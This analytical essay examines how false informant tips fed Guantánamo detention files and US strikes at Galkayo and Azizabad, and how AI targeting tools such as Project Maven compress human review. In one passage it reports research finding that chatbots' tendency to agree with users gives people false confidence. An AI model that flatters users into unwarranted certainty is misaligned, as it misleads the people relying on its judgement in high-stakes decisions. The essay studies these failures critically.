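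In Pakistan the offers could be less specific. In 2004 the journalist Sami Yousafzai visited a village where five Kuwaiti detainees had been staying when they were seized. Villagers said they had sheltered the men and that somebody had then sold them out. One resident recalled helicopters with loudspeakers offering "$1,000 for one Arab", as Hegland reports. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that Pakistan had captured 689 people, handed 369 of them to the United States and earned bounties totalling millions of dollars.

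An ordinary man's past as a fighter was hard to check, unlike Ramzi Yousef's identity. Informants can easily identify an Arab, but a bounty paid for any Arab rewards them for correctly reporting where a man comes from, which is weak evidence of what he did. The bounty arithmetic in the previous section assumed that an informant at least had to accuse someone of fighting, which this kind of bounty does not require.

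Some detainees said Pakistanis had offered not to hand them over in exchange for a bribe. Husain Haqqani, a former adviser to three Pakistani prime ministers, told Hegland that many guilty men knew how to evade capture and had the means to do so. If a captor could either sell a prisoner to the Americans or take a bribe to release him, the men who stayed in custody would tend to be those who couldn't pay, so bounties could bring in innocent men while experienced operatives bought their release.

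### Who captured the men

The Seton Hall study by Denbeaux and colleagues reported that US forces captured only 5% of the detainees, while Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, the Afghan militias that fought the Taliban alongside the Americans, captured 86%. Both widely repeated figures come from 517 tribunal summaries, but the percentages have different denominators.

| Captor | Share of all 517 summaries | Share where the captor or place is known |
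|---|---|---|
| Pakistani authorities, or captured in Pakistan | 36% | 66% |
| Northern Alliance or Afghan authorities | 11% | 20% |
| US forces | 5% | 8% |
| Other coalition forces | 2% | 3% |
| Others | 2% | 3% |
| Not stated | 44% | – |

The 86% is the sum of 66% and 20%, so it covers only the 56% of summaries that name a captor or a place of capture. The comparable US share is 8%. Denbeaux and colleagues argued that the men with no stated captor must also have come from third parties, because the government would know whom its own soldiers had caught. That is plausible, but the summaries can't confirm it. The Pakistani figure also includes everyone captured on Pakistani soil, regardless of who captured them. Some of these men were caught in American-guided raids in cities, and Hegland found the evidence against them fairly strong.

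The Pentagon asked the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, to review the same documents and address the Seton Hall study's criticisms. In *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, Felter and Brachman (2007) dropped one duplicate and found no captor identified in 286 summaries and only limited details in another 42. Of the remaining 188, 158 (84%) named Pakistan's government or the Northern Alliance as the captor. Counting the 42 as well, whose captors included a Pashtun tribe and the Iranian authorities, lowers the share to 69%.

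The two teams disagreed more about what the detainees had done. Denbeaux and colleagues counted 55% as having committed no hostile act against the United States or its allies because their summaries lacked the paragraph that lists such acts. That inference goes somewhat beyond the documents. Felter and Brachman looked for hostile activity anywhere in a summary, including support such as guarding weapons, and found it in 56%. They also classed 73% of the men as a "demonstrated threat", a category that included anyone who had attended a training camp or trained with weapons heavier than a rifle.

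The share of detainees counted as fighters also depended on the definition. Seton Hall counted 8%, using the government's label for each man's tie to a group, while West Point counted 35%, using any role described in the summary. According to JURIST's *CSRT summaries show most Guantanamo detainees pose terror threat* (2007), West Point's report criticised the earlier Seton Hall report for speculative conclusions. West Point's report also contains an error. Its opening pages give 48% as the share of summaries with seven or more pieces of incriminating evidence, but its detailed table gives 48 summaries, or about 9%.

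Both teams analyzed the allegations without verifying them. Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not comment meaningfully on whether the information was true or complete, and Denbeaux and colleagues assumed that the summaries accurately described the government's evidence. If a captor or fellow prisoner had invented a detainee's visit to a training camp, the false claim would have counted as evidence of threat in the West Point study, and the Seton Hall team would have had no way to detect it.

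Wittes, Wyne and colleagues (2008) asked more explicitly what would follow if every allegation were true. Their Brookings Institution study, *The Current Detainee Population of Guantánamo*, covered the 248 men still held there in December 2008. If the allegations were true, 169 of the men had trained in Afghanistan, 88 had been at Tora Bora (the mountain area where US and allied forces fought al-Qaeda in late 2001), and 28 had served on Osama bin Laden's security detail.

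The men's own statements offer a partial check. Excluding the Uighurs, a Muslim minority from China whom the military no longer treated as enemy combatants, 143 men addressed the tribunals. Of these, 92 admitted some affiliation with an armed group and 51 denied any. The 92 included 36 who openly admitted membership or a significant association, and 34 who conceded something less, such as staying in a Taliban or al-Qaeda guesthouse. This is evidence against the idea that the prison held only innocent bystanders. Defence lawyers replied that some men were repeating what they had earlier said under coercion. The study also provides little evidence about the population in 2002, because more than two-thirds of the men had already left.

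### Handed over, sold or innocent

Some of the men Pakistan handed over while bounties were on offer may not have been sold, and those who were sold may not all have been innocent. Pakistan also wanted to strengthen its new alliance with Washington, and could have handed over men it considered dangerous to itself. Neither the Seton Hall nor the West Point study counted bounty payments. The clearest error concerned the Uighurs. The US government conceded that many of them were not enemy combatants, and Denbeaux and colleagues cite a press report that bounty hunters had been paid for them.

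The evidence was not always sound when US forces made the arrest themselves, either. McClatchy (2008), a newspaper group, investigated the cases of 66 released detainees. They included 17 Afghans whom US forces had captured from mid-2002 onwards, and Afghan security officials said at least 12 of the 17 were innocent of the allegations. Mohammed Akhtiar spent three years at Guantánamo because a man with a grudge dating from the 1980s had told the Americans that Akhtiar was an insurgent. A senior Afghan intelligence officer called him a friend of the government. Islamists in the prison knew he was not one of them and beat him.

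In cases like his, the soldiers often had only a poor way to check the tip. A former intelligence operative told Hegland that Afghans reported their enemies as al-Qaeda, and that the Americans took weapons found in the house as confirmation. Since almost every Afghan household had a rifle, the soldiers were nearly as likely to find one if the tip was false as if it was true.

McClatchy found that 34 of the 66 men had connections with militants, though at least 23 of these were foot soldiers, conscripts, volunteers or adventure-seekers. The released men were probably less dangerous than those still held, and the Afghan officials who vouched for some of the 66 may have been biased by their own loyalties. The sample therefore can't give an error rate for the whole prison.

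Mark Jacobson, who worked on detainee policy under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, defended the loose early screening. He told Hegland that, with soldiers still fighting in Afghanistan, it was better to send too many men to Guantánamo than too few. This is a reasonable argument for holding someone briefly on weak evidence, but it depends on a later review to find the mistakes. At a 2004 tribunal, an Afghan named Swatkhan Bahar begged the officers to call people at home who could identify him. A colonel replied that no outside witnesses were available. A McClatchy reporter later found a former Afghan security chief with only a couple of phone calls, and he said that a rival had framed Bahar.

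### Eight men in a third of the files

In April 2011 McClatchy analysed more than 750 leaked Guantánamo threat assessments. Its story, online as Truthout's *WikiLeaks*, traced information from eight prisoners into the files of some 255 men, about a third of everyone held there.

| Informant | Files that used him | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed Basardah | at least 131 | Analysts questioned whether he had first-hand knowledge |
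| Abu Zubaydah | about 127 | Interrogators reportedly waterboarded him at least 83 times |
| Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi | at least 38 | He told the CIA that he had invented claims about Iraq to avoid mistreatment |
| Ali Hassan | 33 | He admitted exaggerating to seem important |
| Muhammad al-Qahtani | at least 31 | He retracted statements after interrogations that reportedly lasted up to 20 hours |
| Mohammed Hashim | 21 | An analyst considered him "only partially truthful" |
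| Abdul Rahim al-Janko | 20 | His accounts varied as he tried to please interrogators |
| Fawaz Mahdi | 6 | He had a severe psychological disorder |

The figures in the middle column add up to about 407. That averages 1.6 of these informants for each of the 255 files, so some files must have used two or more.

A companion story, the Miami Herald's *WikiLeaks reveal prison secrets*, gives "at least 235" men instead of 255. It appeared on the Sunday night when the embargo on the files suddenly ended, and the story with the larger figure includes interviews from the next day, so the count may have grown. The journalists did not explain the difference. Their count for Basardah fell, from at least 135 files in the first story, which describes an unnamed Yemeni who closely matches him, to at least 131 in the second. CBS News' *Gitmo inmate freed after informing on 123 others* reported that the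 Guardian counted 123 men.

None of these figures counts false accusations. In many files the informant accused the detainee directly, but in others the informant supplied only background, such as how two militant groups were related. An analyst who noted that al-Qahtani had retracted his statements still believed the original ones, because other information supported them. In 2011 the Pentagon said reviewers under President Obama had agreed with some of the assessments and disagreed with others.

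Interrogation gave several of these men a stake in what they said. A prisoner who expects abuse to stop when he names someone gains from naming them, just as he would if he expected a reward. This can produce false stories, as when al-Libi described links between Iraq and al-Qaeda and later told the CIA he had done so to escape mistreatment in Egypt.

### How the warnings got lost

In May 2002 an interrogator advised against using Basardah, a Yemeni who described himself as a former jihadist, for further intelligence, citing mental and emotional problems and limited knowledge. He was still informing in January 2006, when he told interrogators that another detainee, Saeed Hatim, had operated heavy weapons on the front lines. In an August 2008 document, according to the Miami Herald, the prison's commander, Rear Admiral Dave Thomas, called Basardah an "invaluable intelligence source" but also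 wrote that his information "should be adequately verified through other sources".

These warnings were in records about the informant. According to Truthout's version of the analysis, analysts rarely repeated them when they used his statements in another man's file. A reader of the second file would see an accusation and have no reason to look up the accuser. Officials used one of Basardah's identifications as an example in a guide to recognising threats. The Admiralty Code, NATO's scheme for grading informants and reports, is meant to attach such doubts to the report itself.

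Detainees' own words lost their context in the same way. Hegland found two examples. During a long interrogation, one man slammed his hands on the table and yelled that he was a terrorist. The interrogators understood this as sarcasm, but his tribunal evidence read "Detainee admitted he is a terrorist". The interrogators were so angry that they found the officer assigned to help him and explained that it was no confession. Another man said he had seen bin Laden five times, all on television news, and his file recorded that he had admitted to knowing bin Laden. A one-line AI summary of an ICE tip could leave out a telling remark just as easily.

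### Building a case as a mosaic

Guantánamo's analysts called their method a mosaic. They rarely had one decisive piece of evidence, so they combined details about where a man was captured, what he had in his pockets, where he had slept and what other prisoners said about him. Rear Admiral Mark Buzby, another of the prison's commanders, told McClatchy that even low-ranking detainees were worth questioning because they helped develop the mosaic.

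Combining weak pieces of evidence can be sound reasoning. If three independent facts are each three times as likely to be true of a fighter as of a civilian, together they multiply the odds that a man is a fighter by 27, although none is convincing alone. But if 90% of fighters and 80% of other men own a rifle, owning one multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and ten independent facts of that strength multiply them by just over three. Facts that all come from one informant add even less, because they are not independent.

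The files contained a lot of the weaker evidence. In the Seton Hall study, the evidence against 39% of the men included rifles, and the evidence against 27% included stays in guesthouses or safe houses. Guesthouses are also ordinary lodgings for travellers in the region. A few summaries mentioned olive drab clothing or a Casio watch. The watch was included because al-Qaeda had used one model's circuit board in bombs. Felter and Brachman accepted that rifles were weaker evidence and put men with only small arms in a lower threat category. In their statistical model, training with or possessing only small arms did not significantly predict evidence of hostile acts.

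### How the statements fared in court

In June 2008 the Supreme Court confirmed that detainees were entitled to habeas corpus, a court's review of whether a detention is lawful. The government had to show that its case was more likely true than not, and it could use hearsay (second-hand statements, which ordinary trials often exclude). *Walton on hearsay* (2009), a ruling by a federal judge in Washington, cites the Supreme Court's earlier suggestion that judges might have to accept hearsay as the government's most reliable available evidence.

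Mohammed el Gharani, a Chadian citizen raised in Saudi Arabia, said he had gone to Pakistan at 14 to study. The U.S. government said he had trained with al-Qaeda, fought at Tora Bora, carried messages for senior figures and belonged to a cell in London. In *Mohammed el Gharani v. George W. Bush* (2009), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that most of these allegations rested wholly or partly on statements from two fellow prisoners.

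Interrogators had described one informant's reliability as undetermined. He was the only source for the claims about the London cell and a stay at a guesthouse, and he contradicted himself about the guesthouse. The other informant was the only source for the claim about Tora Bora, and government staff had warned against relying on him without independent corroboration. *Star informer freed after implicating 123 prisoners* (2011), a Guardian story that compared the ruling with the leaked files, identifies him as Basardah. Both informants placed el Gharani at the same training camp, which looked like corroboration, but their dates were months apart.

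The documents were also weak evidence. Captors had delivered el Gharani to the Americans at Kandahar with eight other men, and it was unclear whose pockets some alleged al-Qaeda letters had come from. Four other detainees had his name and a Saudi phone number. He explained that he had used a guard to pass these details to fellow prisoners in Pakistan so that his family could learn where he was. Leon found this plausible. He noted "substantial and troubling uncertainties" about el Gharani's past but ordered his release, and el Gharani returned to Chad that June. Leon was not sceptical of every government case; in April he denied the petition of another detainee, Hedi Hammamy (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Sliti et al v. Bush et al*, 2009).

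Two other judges rejected Basardah's evidence that year. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ordered the release of Alla Ahmed, found that Basardah's statements had little evidentiary value and wrote that a mosaic of evidence is "only as persuasive as the tiles which compose it". In *Hatim v. Bush*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Ricardo Urbina considered the 2006 accusation about heavy weapons and pointed out that interrogators had known of Basardah's problems for years before they collected it. By then, Hatim had spent more than seven years at Guantánamo without any US court testing the suspicion against him.

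In *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed another of Kessler's release orders because she had considered each piece of evidence separately and discarded it if it proved too little alone. The court was right that weak facts can add up, but a fact that fits an innocent man almost as well, or a statement from an informant whom nobody should believe, adds little to the total. In 2011 the court also set aside Urbina's decision on Hatim and sent the case back, because newer rulings had widened the test for who counted as part of al-Qaeda.

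*Latif v. Obama* (2011) concerned a government report of what a detainee had supposedly said soon after his capture. The majority held that judges should presume such reports to be accurate records unless the detainee shows otherwise. Judge David Tatel dissented because the court knew very little about how officials had produced the report. The presumption covers only whether an official recorded the words correctly, so a judge can still find that an informant lied. But the sarcastic "confession" was an error of recording, so under *Latif* a detainee who faced such an entry would have to show that the record was wrong, perhaps without access to the interrogator who knew it was.

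### Signs of unreliability in the files

An informant who accuses dozens of men deserves a closer look, but the number alone doesn't discredit him. West Point's researchers found references to training camps in 181 summaries, and 44% of those named al-Farouq. Someone who had worked there might recognise many of its roughly 80 alleged trainees. An informant who named men from many unconnected places would be harder to believe.

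Rewards are also an ambiguous sign, because interrogators may give them for true information. Wilber (2009) reports in *Detainee-informer presents quandary for government* that Basardah received his own cell, McDonald's apple pies, chewing tobacco and a truck magazine. He also had a stronger reason to stay useful. According to a tribunal transcript in The Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *Yasim Muhammed Basardah*, other prisoners had beaten him as a suspected spy and threatened to kill him, and he had asked to move to another camp. In March 2009 a federal judge ordered his release, partly because his well-known cooperation made it unlikely that he could rejoin the enemy.

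Dates and places are more useful, because an analyst can compare them with other records. Mohammed al-Tumani, a 19-year-old Syrian, denied at his tribunal that he had attended a training camp. The officer assigned to help him reviewed the classified evidence and found that it came from one prisoner, who claimed al-Tumani was at the camp at a time three months before he entered Afghanistan. The officer then pulled the accuser's file, which showed accusations against more than 60 men. He checked everyone the accuser had placed at that camp and found that none had been in Afghanistan at the stated time.

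Hegland, who reported the case, does not explain how officials knew when each man had arrived, and some of the dates may have come from the detainees themselves. But a few men lying about their travels would be an unlikely explanation for a mismatch in every case. The officer had needed only files the prison already held. The tribunal still declared al-Tumani an enemy combatant.

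## How a false tip becomes an air strike, and what AI changes

A man sent to Guantánamo on a false report could eventually ask a court to release him, as el Gharani did, but an air strike can't be undone. Any check on the report behind it has to happen before the strike, sometimes within minutes. After two American attacks, one in Somalia and one in Afghanistan, local people accused a rival of giving US forces false information. Both attacks came before the US military used AI to find targets in those countries, so they show how such errors can happen without it.

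### Galkayo, September 2016

The town of Galkayo in central Somalia is divided between two rival regional governments. Puntland holds the north and Galmudug holds the south. Both were enemies of al-Shabaab, an insurgent group allied with al-Qaeda, but only Puntland's forces had worked closely with American advisers for years.

Accounts of how the operation began differ. *US Strike on Galmudug Soldiers fuels clan tensions between Puntland and Galmudug* (2016), a briefing first written the day after the attack, gives Puntland's version. On 26 September, seven pickup trucks carrying armed men parked near Buurcad, a hamlet about 20 km east of Galkayo's airport. Puntland's forces heard about them, scouted the position with help from US drones, and identified the group's leader as a known al-Shabaab explosives expert. A US official told the Washington Post that American surveillance imagery raised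 the first suspicion, and that Puntland's men then went to investigate. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, quotes the official's account at length.

American advisers travelled with the patrol until it neared the group. Early on 28 September, in poor visibility, Puntland's men came under fire, according to the official, and asked for air support. A US drone then attacked. One survivor described small aircraft that sounded like flies, followed by three missiles.

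US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, announced it had killed nine al-Shabaab fighters in self-defence. Galmudug replied that 13 of its own soldiers were dead, according to The EastAfrican's *Somalia* (2016). On 29 September the command told journalists it had assessed "all credible evidence" and that reports of non-combatant casualties were incorrect. A day later Defense Secretary Ash Carter said the United States would investigate.

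The review began on 4 October. According to Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab* (2016), the command acknowledged in a draft statement in November that the men were local militia it had first mistaken for al-Shabaab. It counted ten dead and three wounded, while Somali officials put the deaths as high as 22. The command still called the strike lawful, because the militia had attacked a partner force.

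These statements establish that Puntland asked for the strike, that the dead were not al-Shabaab, and that the Americans had believed they were, but not that Puntland lied. Galmudug's information minister said his government suspected Puntland of deliberately giving wrong information to serve its own interest. Puntland denied it, and in October it still maintained that the dead men were al-Shabaab operatives.

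Puntland had a motive. Its forces had fought Galmudug's over the dividing line in November 2015, in clashes that killed about thirty people. In August 2016 al-Shabaab claimed two vehicle bombings in Puntland's part of Galkayo, and many residents there accused Galmudug's authorities of helping the bombers. But this history also makes an honest error plausible. Puntland's officials believed that soldiers from the clan that dominated southern Galkayo were protecting al-Shabaab members from the same clan, so they could easily have thought that armed clansmen near the airport were preparing an attack.

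The American imagery also weakens the simplest version of Galmudug's charge. If the US official was right, the Americans already suspected the group, so the idea did not come entirely from Puntland. The draft statement attributed the strike to Puntland's request "and our own assessment of the situation". The Americans may have had a reason of their own not to question Puntland too closely, since they needed its help against a branch of Islamic State further north.

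### Azizabad, August 2008

On the night of 21–22 August 2008, US special forces and Afghan commandos raided Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. They were looking for Mullah Sadiq, a Taliban commander they expected to find at a meeting there. They came under fire and called in a gunship, which destroyed several houses.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Fighters killed |
|---|---|---|
| US military, first statement | 0 | 30 |
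| US military, later in August | 5–7 | 30–35 |
| UN mission and Afghan government | about 90 | – |
| US military, second investigation | 33 | 22 |

The UN mission said that 60 of the dead were children. The US military opened its second investigation after a mobile-phone video of the bodies became public. The military's new count of civilian deaths was at least four times its previous one, but little more than a third of the UN's.

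Villagers said families had gathered for a memorial to a local man, Timor Shah. They and President Hamid Karzai's office blamed the raid on false information from a rival, and Afghan police arrested three suspects. The US military maintained that its intelligence had been credible.

A 2010 inquiry by the US Senate Armed Services Committee into private security contractors offers some support for each side. Reza Khan, Timor Shah's brother, died in the raid. He had supplied guards to ArmorGroup, a company working at the nearby Shindand airbase under a US-funded contract, and several of them died with him. Another strongman also supplied guards to ArmorGroup, and the two factions were in a deadly feud. The feud gave a rival a reason to inform on the family, but the committee also linked the guard suppliers to the Taliban, so the tip could have been true even if it came from an enemy.

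The parties never agreed on how many of the dead at Azizabad were fighters. This makes the claim of deception harder to assess there than at Galkayo, where the Americans eventually agreed that they had misidentified the dead.

### Checks that might have worked

At Galkayo, a drone could confirm that there were trucks and armed men, but not whose side they were on. According to the briefing, even the two regions' regular forces can be hard to tell apart from clansmen. The footage was evidence independent of Puntland, but its likelihood ratio on whether the men were al-Shabaab was close to 1, because a Galmudug patrol and an al-Shabaab unit would have looked much the same.

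The more useful check was to ask somebody other than Puntland. If Puntland's dates are right, the trucks had been near Buurcad for more than a day, which was long enough to ask Galmudug or the federal government in Mogadishu whether they had men there, though it was too late once the shooting started. If some of the soldiers really were helping al-Shabaab, a call to Galmudug might have warned them. The Americans could have reduced that risk by keeping a general record of where allied forces were stationed along the dividing line.

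At Azizabad, ArmorGroup's records could have explained why there were armed men in Reza Khan's compound. American soldiers in Afghanistan had already mistaken household weapons for confirmation of a tip. Watching the village during the day might have revealed families arriving for a memorial. These checks would not have settled whether Mullah Sadiq was there, but they would have shown the planners that many people in the compound had other reasons to be there.

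In both places, the accuser's history with the accused also mattered. Officers could have learned about it from local people or records of earlier clashes, but not from aerial surveillance.

### How Maven combines feeds

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting. It began with computer vision software that detects objects such as vehicles in images and video. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes how it grew into a system for combining live feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests. Palantir, which also supplies ICE's tip tool, took over, and its Maven Smart System shows the combined feeds on one screen.

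Staff can plan a strike there by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

Human reports can enter such a system by several routes. An informant's statement may be one of the documents that a language model summarises. It may have put a building on a target list years before the building appears on the screen. A tip can also determine where a drone's camera is pointed, and therefore what the video feed shows, even though the feed contains none of the informant's words.

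Like the drone at Galkayo, computer vision can find a vehicle without establishing who is inside. Shabibi gives an example from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's account does not mention an informant.

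### Less time for each report, and more reports acted on

Suppose that 20 analysts each work 12 hours a day reviewing proposed targets. If there are 100 targets a day, an analyst can spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on each. If software raises the number to 1,000, that falls to about 14 minutes, which is enough time to look at an image and read a summary but probably not to find the officer who took the original tip and ask how the informant knew.

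The Decoder reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war with Iran in February 2026. The article also cites a press report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human review was underfunded. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene.

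Greater capacity can also lower the quality of the reports an army acts on. For example, if a staff can follow up 20 tips a week and chooses the best supported, 90% of which are right, it acts on two false tips. If AI lets it follow up 200, and 60% of the additional 180 are right, it acts on 74 false tips a week, even though the software has made no errors. An informant with a weak story is more likely to be believed when the army has time to pursue it.

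A commander could instead keep the number of targets constant and have analysts use the time AI saves to question informants. At 100 targets, a tool that halved the reading time would free more than an hour per target. But commanders in a war usually have strong reasons to want more targets.

### A doubtful answer in an official format

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the story public in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which drew on four people familiar with the episode.

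Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the sequence. Special Operations Command's Pacific branch in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at the command entered it into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to rewrite this answer in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, then circulated it.

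Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Many officers would have doubted a chatbot's guess about a manifest, but in the usual format the same guess looked like the work of an analyst who had checked it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. The report's readers had no routine way to learn which sentences came from a chatbot.

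CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately answer a request either. The public accounts all rest on CNN's four anonymous sources.

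Nothing in them suggests that anyone lied about the ship, but a deliberate falsehood could take the same route. If a competitor had forged the manifest, the chatbot could have repeated the forgery, and the second step would have made it look just as official. Guantánamo's staff were working by hand when they lost caveats and recorded a sarcastic outburst as a confession. A language model can lose caveats from thousands of documents in a day, and its summaries read equally smoothly whether the original was firm or hesitant.

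The ship was saved because somebody decided to go back to the original material, and the boarding took long enough to prepare that there was time to do so. A drone strike in support of a patrol under fire, as at Galkayo, might have been over before anyone looked.

### When a score repeats the tip

An AI system's assessment can seem to confirm a tip that it was partly based on. Suppose that one in ten of the men in a village is a fighter, and that a tip is nine times as likely to name a given fighter as a given civilian. The odds that a man named in a tip is a fighter are then 1 to 9 multiplied by 9, which is even, or 50%. An AI system reads the tip and marks him "likely hostile". If an officer treats this label as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, he multiplies by 9 again and gets 90%. The correct figure is still 50%, because the system added no new evidence.

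A score deserves extra weight if the system has found new evidence, such as phone records that place the man at a militant base. The officer can know whether it has only if he can see what went into the score. Researchers have separately run experiments on how language models themselves weigh different reports.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack in which software gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying him as an enemy. The score is based on translated social-media posts, online contacts, phone calls and his movements. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, can't verify the translations, skips part of the material and confirms the score. A fictional case can't show how often analysts behave like this, but it does show how a formal human review can add very little.

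Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI in this way. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Defense One also cites a Princeton paper that found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence. An analyst who already suspects a ship may therefore mistake a chatbot's agreement for confirmation. Both findings concern users in general, and trained analysts might be more careful or might work under more time pressure.

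### The warning that missed the target list at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The Decoder reports an estimated 120 children killed, while Albergotti puts the total at more than 150 people. US records listed the school's site as a naval facility.

An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, using imagery that was reportedly seven years old, but didn't update its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

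The military's own warning was in one system, but the decision depended on another. Similarly, the doubts about Mohammed Basardah did not reach other detainees' files. At Minab, too, no informant is known to have lied. The record had once been correct, or at least made in good faith, and became false when the building changed use.

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts rather than AI. They said the compound was probably a "deliberate target", one that staff had selected in advance from a list compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer-vision comparison with older images if they had noticed an anomaly. But they needed the comparison most when they had noticed nothing. The former officials could not say whether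 anyone requested one.

The Los Angeles Times also described an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether commanders used it before this strike. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also warned of people relying too much on machine output and cutting short their own review.

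Whether AI contributed indirectly, by increasing the number of targets that reviewers had to check, is still open.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after, and published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

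| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

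This comparison cannot show that AI caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used AI, so the later figure combines strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. There is also no similar region without Maven to compare with Somalia. The counts are minimums based on strikes that people have attributed to the United States, so better reporting alone can raise them.

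The headline of Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events. The article's summary has a more defensible conclusion, that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to those claims, but the data can't show that AI caused the harm or rule out that it prevented some.

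Even perfect counts of civilian casualties would reveal little about deceptive tips. Airwars' figures don't separate strikes prompted by informants from those prompted by camera surveillance. The men killed at Galkayo were mainly or entirely militia fighters, so a similar mistake might barely change a civilian count.

### Errors that AI could catch

The best case for AI in targeting is that it can check far more information than a human reviewer has time to read. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss such signs. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check could run on every target, even when no one is suspicious.

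It would work best against outdated records, because a school leaves public traces. It could also expose a false tip about a place, such as an informant's claim that a clinic is a weapons store, if the clinic appears on a map. But a flag helps only if a reviewer has time to act on it, and maps can also be out of date.

A false claim about a person's loyalty is much harder to check. No public listing would have shown that the men near Buurcad belonged to Galmudug. Automation might still have helped by searching for past conflicts between the accuser and the accused. Puntland and Galmudug had fought over the same dividing line ten months earlier. A language model could have found that history and attached it to Puntland's request for a strike. This would have given an American officer a reason to call Galmudug before the strike, though it would not have shown that Puntland was wrong. Albergotti's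 description of Maven does not mention such a function.

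## Grading the source and the report

Armies mark intelligence reports with a letter that grades the informant and a number that grades the claim. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this scheme during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it under the name Admiralty Code.

### The two scales

The letter rates the source's reliability, based mainly on the informant's past performance. The number rates the information's credibility, based mainly on how well the report fits other information. The two tables below condense the official definitions given in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

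| Letter | Label | When it applies to the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt, and mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt, but has provided valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but has provided valid information before |
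| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, and has a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

| Number | Label | When it applies to the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but agrees with some other information |
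| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed and possible, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

F and 6 are not the worst grades. F, for example, suits an informant who has never reported before.

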